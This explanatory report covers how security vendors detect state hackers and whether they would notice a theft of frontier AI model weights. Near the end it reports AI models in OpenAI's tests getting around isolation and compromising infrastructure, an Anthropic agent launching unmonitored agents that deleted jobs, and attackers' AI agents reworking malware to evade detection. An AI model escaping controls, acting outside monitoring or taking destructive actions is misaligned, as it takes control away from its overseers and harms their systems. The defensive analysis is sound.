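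Google seems willing to fix a flaw that an allied government is using, but less willing to name that government. The fix still protects users, because it stops every government from using the flaw. But users don't learn that someone targeted them, and the fix won't remove an intruder who is already inside.

A customer worried about US spying could use a vendor from another country as a second source of warnings, but the vendor most willing to expose that spying may be one the customer can't trust with its telemetry. The 2018 US defence act banned Kaspersky's products from federal systems after reports that Russian spies had used its antivirus software to steal secret documents. Kaspersky denied any wrongdoing.

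### One company for the service, the security and the warning

Microsoft runs a mail service, sells software to protect it and decides when to warn its users. Holding all three roles helps Microsoft act quickly against an attacker but gives it mixed incentives. A warning about a weakness in the mail service could persuade a customer to leave, or to pay Microsoft for more security. Before 2023, some customers paid for the log that revealed Storm-0558. Several AI developers rent computing from companies that hold the same three roles.

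A security company without a mail service has a different bias from Microsoft's, since it gains customers when people think Microsoft's products are unsafe. Neither company is neutral, so customers are better off when both can detect attacks. Outsiders detected attacks on Microsoft's mail services in 2011 and 2023.

Outsiders can't check decisions that leave no trace outside the company, such as a choice not to warn. The Cyber Safety Review Board could ask about such decisions, but the US government dissolved it in early 2025. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to bring it back with enough staff and the power to demand evidence, which the original Board lacked.

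### What the law requires

Most warnings about state hackers are voluntary. Laws in the European Union and the United States require companies to report some breaches, but few of these laws cover a vendor that sees state hackers attacking someone else.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to requiring a warning when mail is stolen. A company that holds personal data for another, as Microsoft does for Norvik's mailboxes, must tell that customer about a breach without undue delay. A company that decides for itself how it uses people's data must tell those people directly if a breach is likely to put them at high risk.

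The NIS2 Directive sets security duties for 18 critical sectors and covers cloud providers and companies that manage other firms' security. These companies must report significant incidents to the authorities. When a significant threat could affect their customers, they must tell those customers what they can do about it and, "where appropriate", describe the threat itself. A state group's campaign against a vendor's customers might well count as such a threat, but the wording leaves the vendor considerable room to decide.

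The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to tell affected users about flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Under the Act's text, this duty starts on 11 September 2026, more than a year before most of the other requirements apply.

The United States has no general federal law that requires a vendor to tell a customer about state hackers. Individual states require notice when someone obtains certain kinds of personal data, such as social security numbers, but a diplomat's private letters might contain none. A federal law passed in 2022 will require infrastructure companies to report major incidents to CISA, a federal agency, but this doesn't guarantee that other victims will hear anything. In March 2026 the Atlantic Council reported that the law's final rule had slipped to May. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits companies to share what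 they know but doesn't require it.

| What the vendor has seen | European Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A failed attempt on a customer's account | Usually voluntary, unless the NIS2 rule on threats applies | Voluntary, unless a contract says otherwise |
| A spy reading personal data in mail it hosts for a company | Must tell the company | Depends on the data, the state and the contract |
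| An intruder on a customer's own server | Mainly depends on the contract | Mainly depends on the contract |
| An intruder at a company that isn't a customer | Generally voluntary | Generally voluntary |

If the Hotmail attack happened today, the Uighur émigré in Europe would probably have a legal right to be told, because the attackers used a flaw in Microsoft's service to read private mail and the danger to the victim was serious. Resetting the password without explaining why wouldn't be enough. But Microsoft could still decide whether to say that it suspected China.

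## Which intrusions do vendors fail to see?

A legal duty to warn customers can apply only to intrusions the vendor has noticed. Vendors miss some intrusions because no record reaches them, and others because the records look like ordinary work. This happens in six kinds of cases: the victim isn't a customer, the machine has no sensor, the equipment can't run one, the intruder uses valid accounts and ordinary tools, nobody kept or shared the logs, or the vendor sells little in the region.

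### Missing customers, machines and regions

If the shipyard next to Norvik buys its sensor from another company, Norvik's vendor receives no telemetry from the shipyard and can't search its records. The vendor might still learn of an intrusion there by luck, for example if investigators find the shipyard's files on a server the attacker rented.

Customers have gaps too, because someone has to install the sensor on each machine. Suppose Norvik puts it on 600 laptops and 38 of its 40 servers. If the vendor's console lists only machines that report to it, it will show 638 healthy machines and omit the two forgotten servers. Intruders don't pick machines at random and may need only one, so even 99.7 percent coverage may not be enough. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to look for active network addresses missing from their sensor's reports. Their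 examples of forgotten devices include equipment that staff meant to retire and trial units from salespeople.

A vendor also knows little about intrusions in countries where it has few customers. The security companies whose software China has banned, for example, presumably see few of those in China. A group could attack ministries in such a country for years and still look new to the vendor when it first attacks a customer elsewhere.

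Buyers can't easily correct for this bias. The blog post *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence* points out that customers probably don't know how a vendor's sensors are distributed. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid threat intelligence, the reports and lists of indicators that vendors sell. One, in Japan, found the market too focused on the United States and couldn't use some of the information.

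### Equipment, accounts and logs

Edge devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways usually run software that only the manufacturer can change, so customers can't install EDR on them. Hypervisors pose a similar problem, because a sensor inside a virtual server records what happens in that server but not what an intruder does to the hypervisor underneath it.

A vendor can still detect an attack on an edge device, even if the device has no sensor. Spies usually want information stored elsewhere, and the next machine they enter might have a sensor. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft described an intruder who broke into an F5 firewall and moved from there to a Linux machine inside the victim's network.

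A vendor may miss an intruder who signs in with a real password and uses the same tools as the administrators, even if it has a complete record of the intrusion. More sensors won't solve this, because they would record the same ordinary-looking activity. Microsoft's 2026 annual report has a section on the problem, titled "Legitimate access becomes the threat".

Vendors miss some intrusions because the record of them doesn't exist or never reaches the vendor. The customer may not have switched logging on, may have deleted old logs to save storage, or may keep logs on a device that doesn't send them anywhere. Yoder and colleagues say that organisations often lack a complete list of their appliances, don't monitor them and leave them out of central logging. Most of Storm-0558's victims in 2023 lacked the one log that would have exposed the group.

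### How the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden

The hackers who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder return to a network), benefited from several of these gaps at once. Google first described the program in April 2024, according to *Google warns of Brickstorm backdoor targeting U.S. legal and tech sectors* (Paganini, 2025). From March 2025, Mandiant investigated BRICKSTORM intrusions in the United States, most notably at law firms, online software providers, outsourcing firms and technology companies.

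Yoder and colleagues attribute the intrusions to UNC5221 and closely related clusters, all with suspected links to China. Others have treated UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon as the same group, but Google considers them separate.

The group could use many of its victims to reach other targets. Google has high confidence that it broke into software providers to get into their customers' systems or steal customer data the providers held. From technology companies, the group could steal material that would help it find new flaws in widely used products. The law firms held information about US national security and international trade.

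Yoder and colleagues don't say what first alerted the victims. In several cases the intruders had already removed BRICKSTORM from the machines, and investigators found it only by examining backups. Those discoveries depended on whether the victim had kept old backups, which has little to do with how good its sensors were.

Ordinary sensors missed the backdoor mainly because the group installed it on appliances that can't run EDR. The group most consistently targeted VMware's hypervisors and the servers that manage them. From there it often moved with valid credentials, so its sign-ins looked like an administrator's. Yoder and colleagues write that its methods for moving between systems and stealing data produced little or no security telemetry.

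Across its investigations, Mandiant never saw the group reuse a malware file or a control domain. Searching for one victim's files and domains would have found none of the other victims, so analysts had to search for the group's habits.

Part of the campaign did leave records with a platform owner, Microsoft. The group often read the email of particular people, including developers, system administrators and staff whose work interested the Chinese government. It used applications with permission to open any mailbox in the victim's Microsoft 365 tenant. Microsoft's MailItemsAccessed log records that kind of access, so the cloud could hold evidence even when the victim's sensor vendor had none. That evidence would reveal the intrusion only if someone noticed that an approved application was behaving oddly.

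### 393 days of access and 90 days of logs

The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. A victim that discovers an intruder on day 393 and keeps logs for 90 days has no records from before day 303, so it cannot study how the intruder got in or what they copied during the first ten months.

| How long the victim keeps logs | First day with records | Share of a 393-day intrusion recorded |
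| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | Day 363 | 8% |
| 90 days | Day 303 | 23% |
| 180 days | Day 213 | 46% |
| 365 days | Day 28 | 93% |

Even a full year of logs would start four weeks after the break-in. Mandiant consistently struggled to work out how the group had entered, often because the evidence no longer existed. It confirmed in at least one case that the group had used a previously unknown flaw. If nobody knows how an intruder got in, the victim can't be sure of keeping them out, and the vendor can't warn other customers about the weakness.

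Short log retention also hides intrusions that have ended. If a victim keeps logs for 90 days and first searches them four months after the intruder left, the search will find no trace of the intrusion, so a clean result doesn't rule out intrusions that ended before the logs begin.

The 393 days is an average, not a median, so the typical BRICKSTORM intrusion may have been shorter. But investigators can count only from the earliest surviving trace, so some intrusions may have begun earlier than Mandiant could show.

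### How Mandiant helped others search

Mandiant published the fingerprints of three BRICKSTORM files but warned that searching for exact matches was unlikely to find anything. It also released detection rules that look for patterns in the program's code. These patterns can remain even after the group alters the program.

Some backup systems can run these rules on everything they store, and Mandiant knew of multiple customers who had found BRICKSTORM this way. Backups are especially useful because a copy from last year may still exist after the logs are gone.

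Mandiant released a scanner for the appliances themselves, which works without an EDR sensor. It also published a checklist that starts with a full inventory of appliances and then covers suspicious behaviour, such as a firewall contacting internet addresses that don't belong to its manufacturer or signing in to an employee's Windows computer. Firewalls rarely do either in normal use, so a search for these events should produce few false alarms.

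The scanner can find some intrusions at organisations that aren't Google's customers, but they have to hear about it and have someone to run it. A firm like Norvik might have neither the time nor a list of its appliances. A clean scan also can't rule out a past intrusion, since the group sometimes removed the program. Yoder and colleagues don't give a total number of victims, and Google probably wouldn't hear about every infection the scanner found.

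### How much do two vendors' findings overlap?

Researchers can rarely compare what leading vendors know, because subscriptions to the vendors' own intelligence cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year and the licences forbid customers to share it. Bouwman and colleagues got access because one of them was an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors, which their paper doesn't name. The intern analysed the data on site and gave the other researchers only the combined results.

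The data included 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. In a sample from late 2018, the two vendors' lists had 44 indicators in common. These made up 13.0 percent of the first vendor's list but only 1.3 percent of the second's, which was about ten times as long.

The vendors could have been following different hackers, so Bouwman and colleagues also compared 22 groups that both vendors claimed to track. The average overlap was 2.8 percent for internet addresses, 4.0 percent for domains and 2.5 percent for file fingerprints. The highest figure for any group was 21 percent. If anything, the method should have overstated the overlap, because it allowed matches between indicators that the vendors had published almost a year apart. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it more than a month after the first on average.

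These figures come from one customer's subscriptions, which covered three to five of the topic areas each vendor sold. They leave out a bulk list from one vendor because the other had no equivalent. Vendors also hold telemetry that they never turn into published indicators, so the study compares only what they sold.

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with recent data from two leading vendors, but later studies of other sources suggest a similar result. Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, collected addresses and domains linked to six serious software flaws from 16 providers. They report "minimal overlap" but give no percentage, so their study is weak confirmation.

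In their data, the providers eventually listed 149 addresses for a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit. The first batch contained 44 percent of them, so a customer who searched only on the first day would have missed more than half. Five days later, the total had reached 98 percent. The first batch came about a month after the flaw became public. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar delay at one provider, which published indicators 30 days after the attackers' activity had peaked.

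A new source of threat data can also add a lot when established sources don't yet cover a subject well. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman and Le Pochat studied a large community that shared threat data during the COVID-19 pandemic. When the community added domains to its blocklist, existing detection services had already detected 58.4 percent of them overall, but only 25.1 percent of those related to COVID-19.

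### How much do all the vendors miss?

Biologists use overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch another sample. If 13 percent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 13 percent of all the fish. The same estimate for two vendors' lists is:

total ≈ (length of first list × length of second list) / number of shared entries

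The published percentages imply that the two vendors' lists in the late-2018 sample had about 340 and 3,400 indicators. With 44 indicators on both lists, the estimated total is about 26,000. The vendors together had about 3,700 different indicators, or 14 percent of that total.

This estimate could be far off in either direction. It assumes the vendors find indicators independently and every indicator is equally easy to find. If the vendors have customers in different countries or industries, their lists will overlap little even if each covers its own customers well, and the estimate will be too high. If both find the same careless attackers and miss the careful ones, it will be too low. Both probably happen, and nobody has an independent count to check the estimate against.

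The 14 percent overlap doesn't measure the share of intrusions that vendors catch. If a group uses a different server for every victim, two vendors could each detect half of its intrusions and have no addresses in common. The low overlap does weaken an argument that CrowdStrike's Vincenzo Iozzo made in 2019, that attackers detected on one machine have to scrap all their infrastructure. That can't be generally true if each vendor knows only a small part of the infrastructure and the attacker uses different parts for different victims.

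Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026) found a more encouraging result for known attacks. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, they looked at which public sources had published something relevant to 54 attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024. Research by leading vendors covered 42 of them, or 78 percent. Adding the best second type of source raised the total to 50, and adding a third raised it to 52.

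But this test is much easier to pass than matching indicators, because one relevant report from any leading vendor was enough, even if it came out after the attack. Emeksiz and colleagues also included only attacks that had confirmed effects on operations and at least one relevant public signal by the day of the attack. An intrusion that nobody noticed couldn't be among the 54, so the study can't show how many attacks every source missed.

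One way around this problem is to plant something and see which vendors find it. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, put marked network indicators in program files, submitted the files to security companies, and tracked how the indicators spread. Because the researchers know what they submitted, they can tell which companies never pick it up. However, this measures how well vendors process and share files they receive, not whether they would notice a spy.

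### What a second vendor adds

Low overlap suggests that each vendor sees a different part of an attacker's activity, which is a good reason to use more than one. A customer can also check one vendor against another. A bank that Bouwman and colleagues interviewed was facing an advanced attacker and asked four vendors what they knew. Two were right, one had nothing, and the bank's own data showed that the fourth was completely wrong.

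A second vendor adds much less if it has the same gap as the first. Norvik could buy two EDR products and still have no sensor on its VPN gateway. For the same money, it might learn more by collecting the gateway's logs or recording which addresses the gateway contacts. The results of Emeksiz and colleagues also support combining different types of source, since the best second source in their study was a different type from vendor research.

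Customers don't put much pressure on vendors to find what they miss. Most of the professionals in the Bouwman interviews wanted fewer false alarms, because checking alarms takes analysts' time. Only half mentioned coverage, and they meant reports about threats relevant to their organisation rather than a complete list of an attacker's servers. They preferred short, carefully chosen lists, which probably miss more. This is understandable, because they have to deal with every false alarm but may never hear about an intrusion the vendor missed.

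### Sensors on Linux servers

Some of these gaps are shrinking. Most appliances still can't run EDR, but vendors now sell sensors for ordinary Linux servers and for programs that customers run in the cloud. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes how Microsoft investigated AI-assisted intrusions on Linux servers, including one at an internet provider.

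Microsoft could follow that intrusion almost minute by minute. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that the intruder was searching subscriber records about seven minutes after the first command Microsoft recovered, and had installed remote-control programs on three more servers within 13 minutes. The victim's servers were in contact with an address that hosted the console of CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for authorised security testing, and this contact linked the tool to the attack. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) describes evidence as detailed as a change in a tool's timeout from six seconds to eight.

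Microsoft also found similar task labels and command styles in seven other intrusions, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). The targets included a government body, a national rail operator and a retailer. Microsoft couldn't tie the intrusions to a single operator or campaign. It would have had little chance of noticing the similarities without detailed records from Linux servers.

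The intrusion at the internet provider lasted a few hours from the first recovered contact to containment, compared with an average of 393 days for BRICKSTORM. Better records probably explain only part of the difference. The intruder worked fast and kept trying new approaches after failures, which leaves far more evidence than patient spying does. Microsoft's timings also leave out any preparation before the activity it observed. By the time of containment, the intruder had already been searching subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers.

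## Would a frontier AI developer's vendors see a theft of model weights?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable AI models. Their most valuable files are model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. Employees of these companies read email, sign in to cloud services and work on laptops much as Norvik's do, so vendors would see some of a thief's activity before the thief reached the weights.

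No theft of weights from any of the three appears to be publicly known. The closest known cases are a leak, a theft of other trade secrets and a breach of a messaging system. In 2023 someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online, after Meta had shared them with approved researchers. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but the files described Google's computing systems, not model weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that a hacker also reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology.

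The lack of a known case is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab that didn't notice the copying would find nothing missing. Labs also don't always publicise break-ins. The public learned of a break-in at OpenAI only in July 2024, more than a year after it happened.

### Who guards the developers' networks?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have announced which vendor's sensors run on its laptops and servers, or which firm it would call after a break-in. Keeping this private makes sense because an attacker could use the information to prepare, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a vendor that tracks Storm-0940 or the BRICKSTORM group would have any records from inside either lab.

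More is public about the labs' own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises Financial Times reporting, reports that OpenAI appointed a former FBI official as its head of corporate security in August 2025 and has hired from the CIA. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the National Security Agency, sits on OpenAI's board. Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its employees, and says it vets staff strictly. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

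A security specialist's blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists ten controls that Anthropic described in its *Risk Report* (2026) for protecting model weights. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and only approved programs may run. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave and monitors its systems centrally for unusual activity. It redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

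Business deals between labs and security vendors are weak evidence of who protects the labs. CrowdStrike made arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, but these concern the use or resale of AI models. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gives outside organisations access to a powerful model to find flaws in important software. In both cases the lab is the supplier. CrowdStrike may separately protect one or both labs.

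### When the cloud host is a rival

OpenAI runs much of its computing on Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud host can generally see who signs in to manage the rented machines, when the machines start and stop, and how much data leaves them. It usually sees much less of what happens inside the machines, and it may not know which stored files are weights.

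Microsoft and Google also sell AI models that compete with their cloud customers' models. If Google saw a known state group enter Anthropic's storage, it would still have good reasons to warn Anthropic, because Anthropic is a large customer, Google has invested in it, and a Chinese competitor with Claude's weights would threaten Google too. Google would have less incentive to do so if the intruder got in through a flaw in Google's cloud, because it would have to admit the failure and Anthropic could move its work to Amazon.

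The law probably would not settle whether a host must warn a lab about a theft of its weights. The European rules that come closest to requiring a warning protect personal data, but weights are mainly a trade secret. In the United States, a host's duty to warn would depend largely on its contract. Labs spend billions of dollars on computing, so they can negotiate strict contracts, but they and their hosts seldom publish the terms.

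Rivalry can also make a lab reluctant to share evidence. Microsoft needed the State Department's help to find Storm-0558 in 2023, and a host investigating a theft of weights would probably need the lab's help too. OpenAI might hesitate to let Google's Mandiant examine the servers that hold its newest model. An investigator with no AI business would be easier to trust, but would know less about the host's systems.

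Some evidence suggests that hosts and rivals warn each other. News reports in January 2025 said Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they linked to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, and had told OpenAI. Particle.news' *U.S. AI Rivals Join Forces to Block Chinese Model Copying* says Microsoft and OpenAI investigated after DeepSeek released its R1 model. However, Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, and the warning exposed no fault in Microsoft's products. The case shows that a host can spot misuse of a lab's service, but not what the host would do if its own mistake had let the intruder in.

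### How strong are the labs' defences?

The think tank RAND rates a developer's protection of its weights on a five-step scale, according to the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it could probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional making an opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
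| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or an insider | Ten specialists, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion |

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, and described their systems as highly vulnerable to state hackers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) summarised the story the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) gives a fuller account and attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security,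 said on the record that neither was fully at level 3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. That criticism is fair, because outside reviewers could miss protections the company keeps secret, though they could also miss weaknesses. Reuters couldn't verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

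Anthropic's own account supports the main conclusion. Its August report said that its safeguards were meant to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use chains of previously unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer could stop either group. Anthropic has an interest in saying this about its competitors, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* also judges frontier companies' security to be roughly level 3.

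These ratings mainly concern preventing theft. A lab at level 3 might still notice a state attacker it couldn't keep out, and Anthropic may still be looking for such attackers even though it has declared them out of scope. But an operation with a hundred people and a year to work could put far more effort into avoiding detection than the mass campaigns behind most nation-state notifications.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to". Rosen wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. These measures could slow research, a serious drawback for companies racing each other. Rosen also wants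 the US government to give labs classified threat assessments. That might help detection, since an intelligence agency may know about a state's plans before any vendor has a trace to search for. A former member of Anthropic's security team made a similar judgement in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, but thought the problem could be solved with enough work.

### Where a theft would leave traces

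A state campaign to steal weights would probably pass through several stages, though not always in this order, and an insider could skip some of them.

| Stage | Who could see it | Recognisable at other victims? | Who must notice if no vendor does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approaches to staff | Email and networking platforms | Often, if the same false identity appears elsewhere | Recruiters, colleagues, insider-risk staff |
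| Stolen sign-ins | Platform owner | Often, if the attacker reuses servers | The employee, or the team that manages accounts |
| Movement through office systems | Sensor vendor | Sometimes, if the attacker reuses tools | The lab's security analysts |
| Access to the training or serving cluster | Cloud host, in part | Rarely | Engineers who know what is normal there |
| Copying out | Cloud host, as traffic | Rarely, apart from the destination | The lab's limits and alarms on outgoing data |
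| Use abroad | Usually no vendor | Only if the thief offers the model to others | Intelligence agencies, or the lab's researchers |

Companies can easily compare some attempts to infiltrate their staff. Anthropic's filing before its stock market listing in November 2026 said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", Constantin reports. Someone who applies to dozens of technology firms under one invented name may already be known to several of them. Anthropic also warned that states or competitors could put pressure on people after they join. If a foreign official threatens an engineer's parents, no software records it, and the lab depends on the engineer or a colleague to report it. Constantin also mentions a listening device in an OpenAI meeting room, which a security vendor would not see either.

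Platform owners have their best chance of spotting an attack at the next stage, when the hackers use stolen sign-ins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group, probably Midnight Blizzard, that used Claude in its hacking. The group stole Microsoft 365 sign-in tokens and took mail from at least eight organisations. If it used the same servers against an AI lab, a vendor that had investigated any of those eight breaches could recognise the servers.

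Staff also have personal accounts, which the lab may not monitor at all. Google or Microsoft might warn an engineer about an attack on a private mailbox, but the lab would usually learn about it only if the engineer passed the warning on. Labs could close much of this gap with little effort by asking employees to report every such warning, including those that look like spam.

The sensor vendor sees the most as the intruder moves through office systems. It would miss the same things it misses at any other company, including activity on edge devices like those the BRICKSTORM group used. Office systems rarely hold weights, but they hold information about how to reach the weights, as the 2023 break-in at OpenAI suggests. The Russian group in Anthropic's report had AI agents that checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. A vendor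 would therefore have less time to use the fingerprint of a file found at one victim to find the next victim.

The cluster that trains or serves a model is unlike anything at the vendor's other customers, so a rule that describes normal behaviour at an insurer or shipyard is of little use there. The lab's engineers are in much the same position as the State Department's analysts were in 2023. They know which programs should read the weights, when, and from which machines, so a simple rule they wrote themselves might catch an intruder that a general product would miss.

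Odd behaviour is harder to spot in labs' research systems because they are unusually busy. During OpenAI's security tests, its own models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. They also got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Analysts therefore have to work out whether an alert comes from a foreign spy, a misbehaving model or a researcher's experiment. Anthropic's automated monitors check some kinds of internal AI use in full but only a small sample of others.

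*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee gave an AI agent a task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. If the agent had only read files, the company might never have known. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have prevented the problem.

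Outsiders have also alerted Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 a tip led the company to contractors who had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They could use the model but did not reach its weights, and Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Mandiant would count this as an external notification in its figures.

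### How limits on copying buy time

Microsoft could revoke the signing key that Storm-0558 stole, but a lab has no way to disable a stolen copy of its model's weights. Discovering the theft afterwards would still help the lab fix the weakness and warn others. To protect the model itself, someone has to notice the theft before the thief has copied most of it.

A limit on outgoing data gives people more time to notice a theft. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, so the file is two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about four and a half hours at a billion bits per second, but 18.5 days at ten million. If the lab has a 2 percent chance of noticing on any given day at either speed, the slower speed raises its chance of noticing before the copying is finished roughly 80-fold, from about 0.4 percent to 31 percent.

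A lab can set such limits more tightly than its cloud host can, because the lab knows where its weights are and how rarely they should leave. The host sees customers move terabytes every day for backups and research, and without more information it can't tell that one transfer contains the weights.

After the theft, the attacker can run the model on its own machines, and neither the lab nor its vendors would receive any records of its use. If the attacker sold access to the model, the lab's researchers might recognise its answers. But similar answers alone wouldn't prove that anyone had taken the weights, because training another model on the original's outputs, which is called distillation, can produce similar answers too.

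### One lab, three labs or a hundred targets

By the detection formula from earlier, a thief who chooses few targets is much less likely to be noticed. With 30 percent coverage and a 10 percent chance of detection at each covered victim, a vendor has a 95 percent chance of noticing a campaign against 100 organisations. For three labs, the chance is about 9 percent (1 − 0.97³), or about 7 percent in the all-or-nothing version (0.1 × (1 − 0.7³)). For a single lab, it is 3 percent in both versions.

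The 30 percent figure is for a single vendor chosen without knowing whom it protects. A frontier developer surely has some vendor's sensors and some platform owner's logs, so all vendors together should cover close to 100 percent of these developers. The chance of detection at each lab is much harder to estimate and matters more.

| Coverage and chance of detection | One lab | Three labs, independent | Three labs, all or nothing |
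| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% covered, 10% detection | 3% | 9% | 7% |
| All covered, 1% detection | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| All covered, 10% detection | 10% | 27% | 10% |
| All covered, 50% detection | 50% | 88% | 50% |

The true figure could be higher or lower than 10 percent. A lab that fears spies can pay analysts to read low-priority alerts, which Norvik couldn't do. But a state that wants one particular model can study that lab for months and save its best methods for that theft. Nobody outside the labs has the data to tell which row of the table is right, and the labs may not know either.

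If the same attacker reuses its servers and programs against the three labs and 97 other organisations, and detections are independent, the vendor will almost certainly find the attacker somewhere, most likely at one of the 97. It can then search the records of every other customer. If each lab has a 30 percent chance of being a customer and the search finds 80 percent of intrusions at customers, the vendor has a 56 percent chance of finding the attacker at at least one lab. Allowing for the small chance that the vendor never finds a first victim lowers this to about 53 percent, compared with 9 percent for the attacker who prepared only for the labs.

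The extra victims help much less in the all-or-nothing version, where the chance of finding the intruder at a lab stays at about 7 percent. A tip from outside, such as an address found by a victim's own staff, would raise that chance.

A lab's own monitoring can easily matter more than the vendor's. If a lab has a 50 percent chance of noticing the intrusion itself, adding the vendor's independent 3 percent chance raises the total to only 51.5 percent. If three labs each had that 50 percent chance and their detections were independent, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one noticed without any vendor's help. But the other two would benefit only if the first told them quickly. A lab might hesitate because the news could frighten its customers and investors or reveal how its clusters work.

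### How developers recognised the distillation campaigns

AI developers have already recognised one kind of attack across several companies. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using accounts, often fraudulent ones, to extract billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since late 2024. It doesn't accuse them of copying weights.

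The developers had found much of the activity before the advisory, and their own request logs provided the best published evidence. OpenAI had been drawing attention to distillation since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The agencies may have added their own intelligence, since their judgement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns can hardly rest on request logs alone.

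Anthropic's method resembled how a security vendor builds a cluster. The company matched internet addresses, payment methods and timing across apparently unrelated accounts, and found the same unusual prompts arriving tens of thousands of times. Details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their services, which makes the attribution more convincing than Anthropic's claim alone.

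The scale of Alibaba's campaign made it possible to detect. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. One account at that level might belong to a busy software team, but thousands of accounts that all ask for the model's reasoning in the same way are much harder to explain innocently.

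One developer's logs sometimes exposed an attack on another. Anthropic found that Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, was distilling the hacking skills of another US lab's leading model. It could see this because Zhipu used Claude to grade the other model's answers. Some of the fraudulent accounts in Alibaba's network also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so tracing that network helped expose those two companies as well.

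The advisory says DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train models that included R1, but Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, months after R1 came out. This error is a reason to treat the advisory's lists of models cautiously, but it doesn't undermine the larger accusation, which several developers support with their own evidence. However, developers have a commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* points out that many AI companies distil models legitimately and face lawsuits over their own training data.

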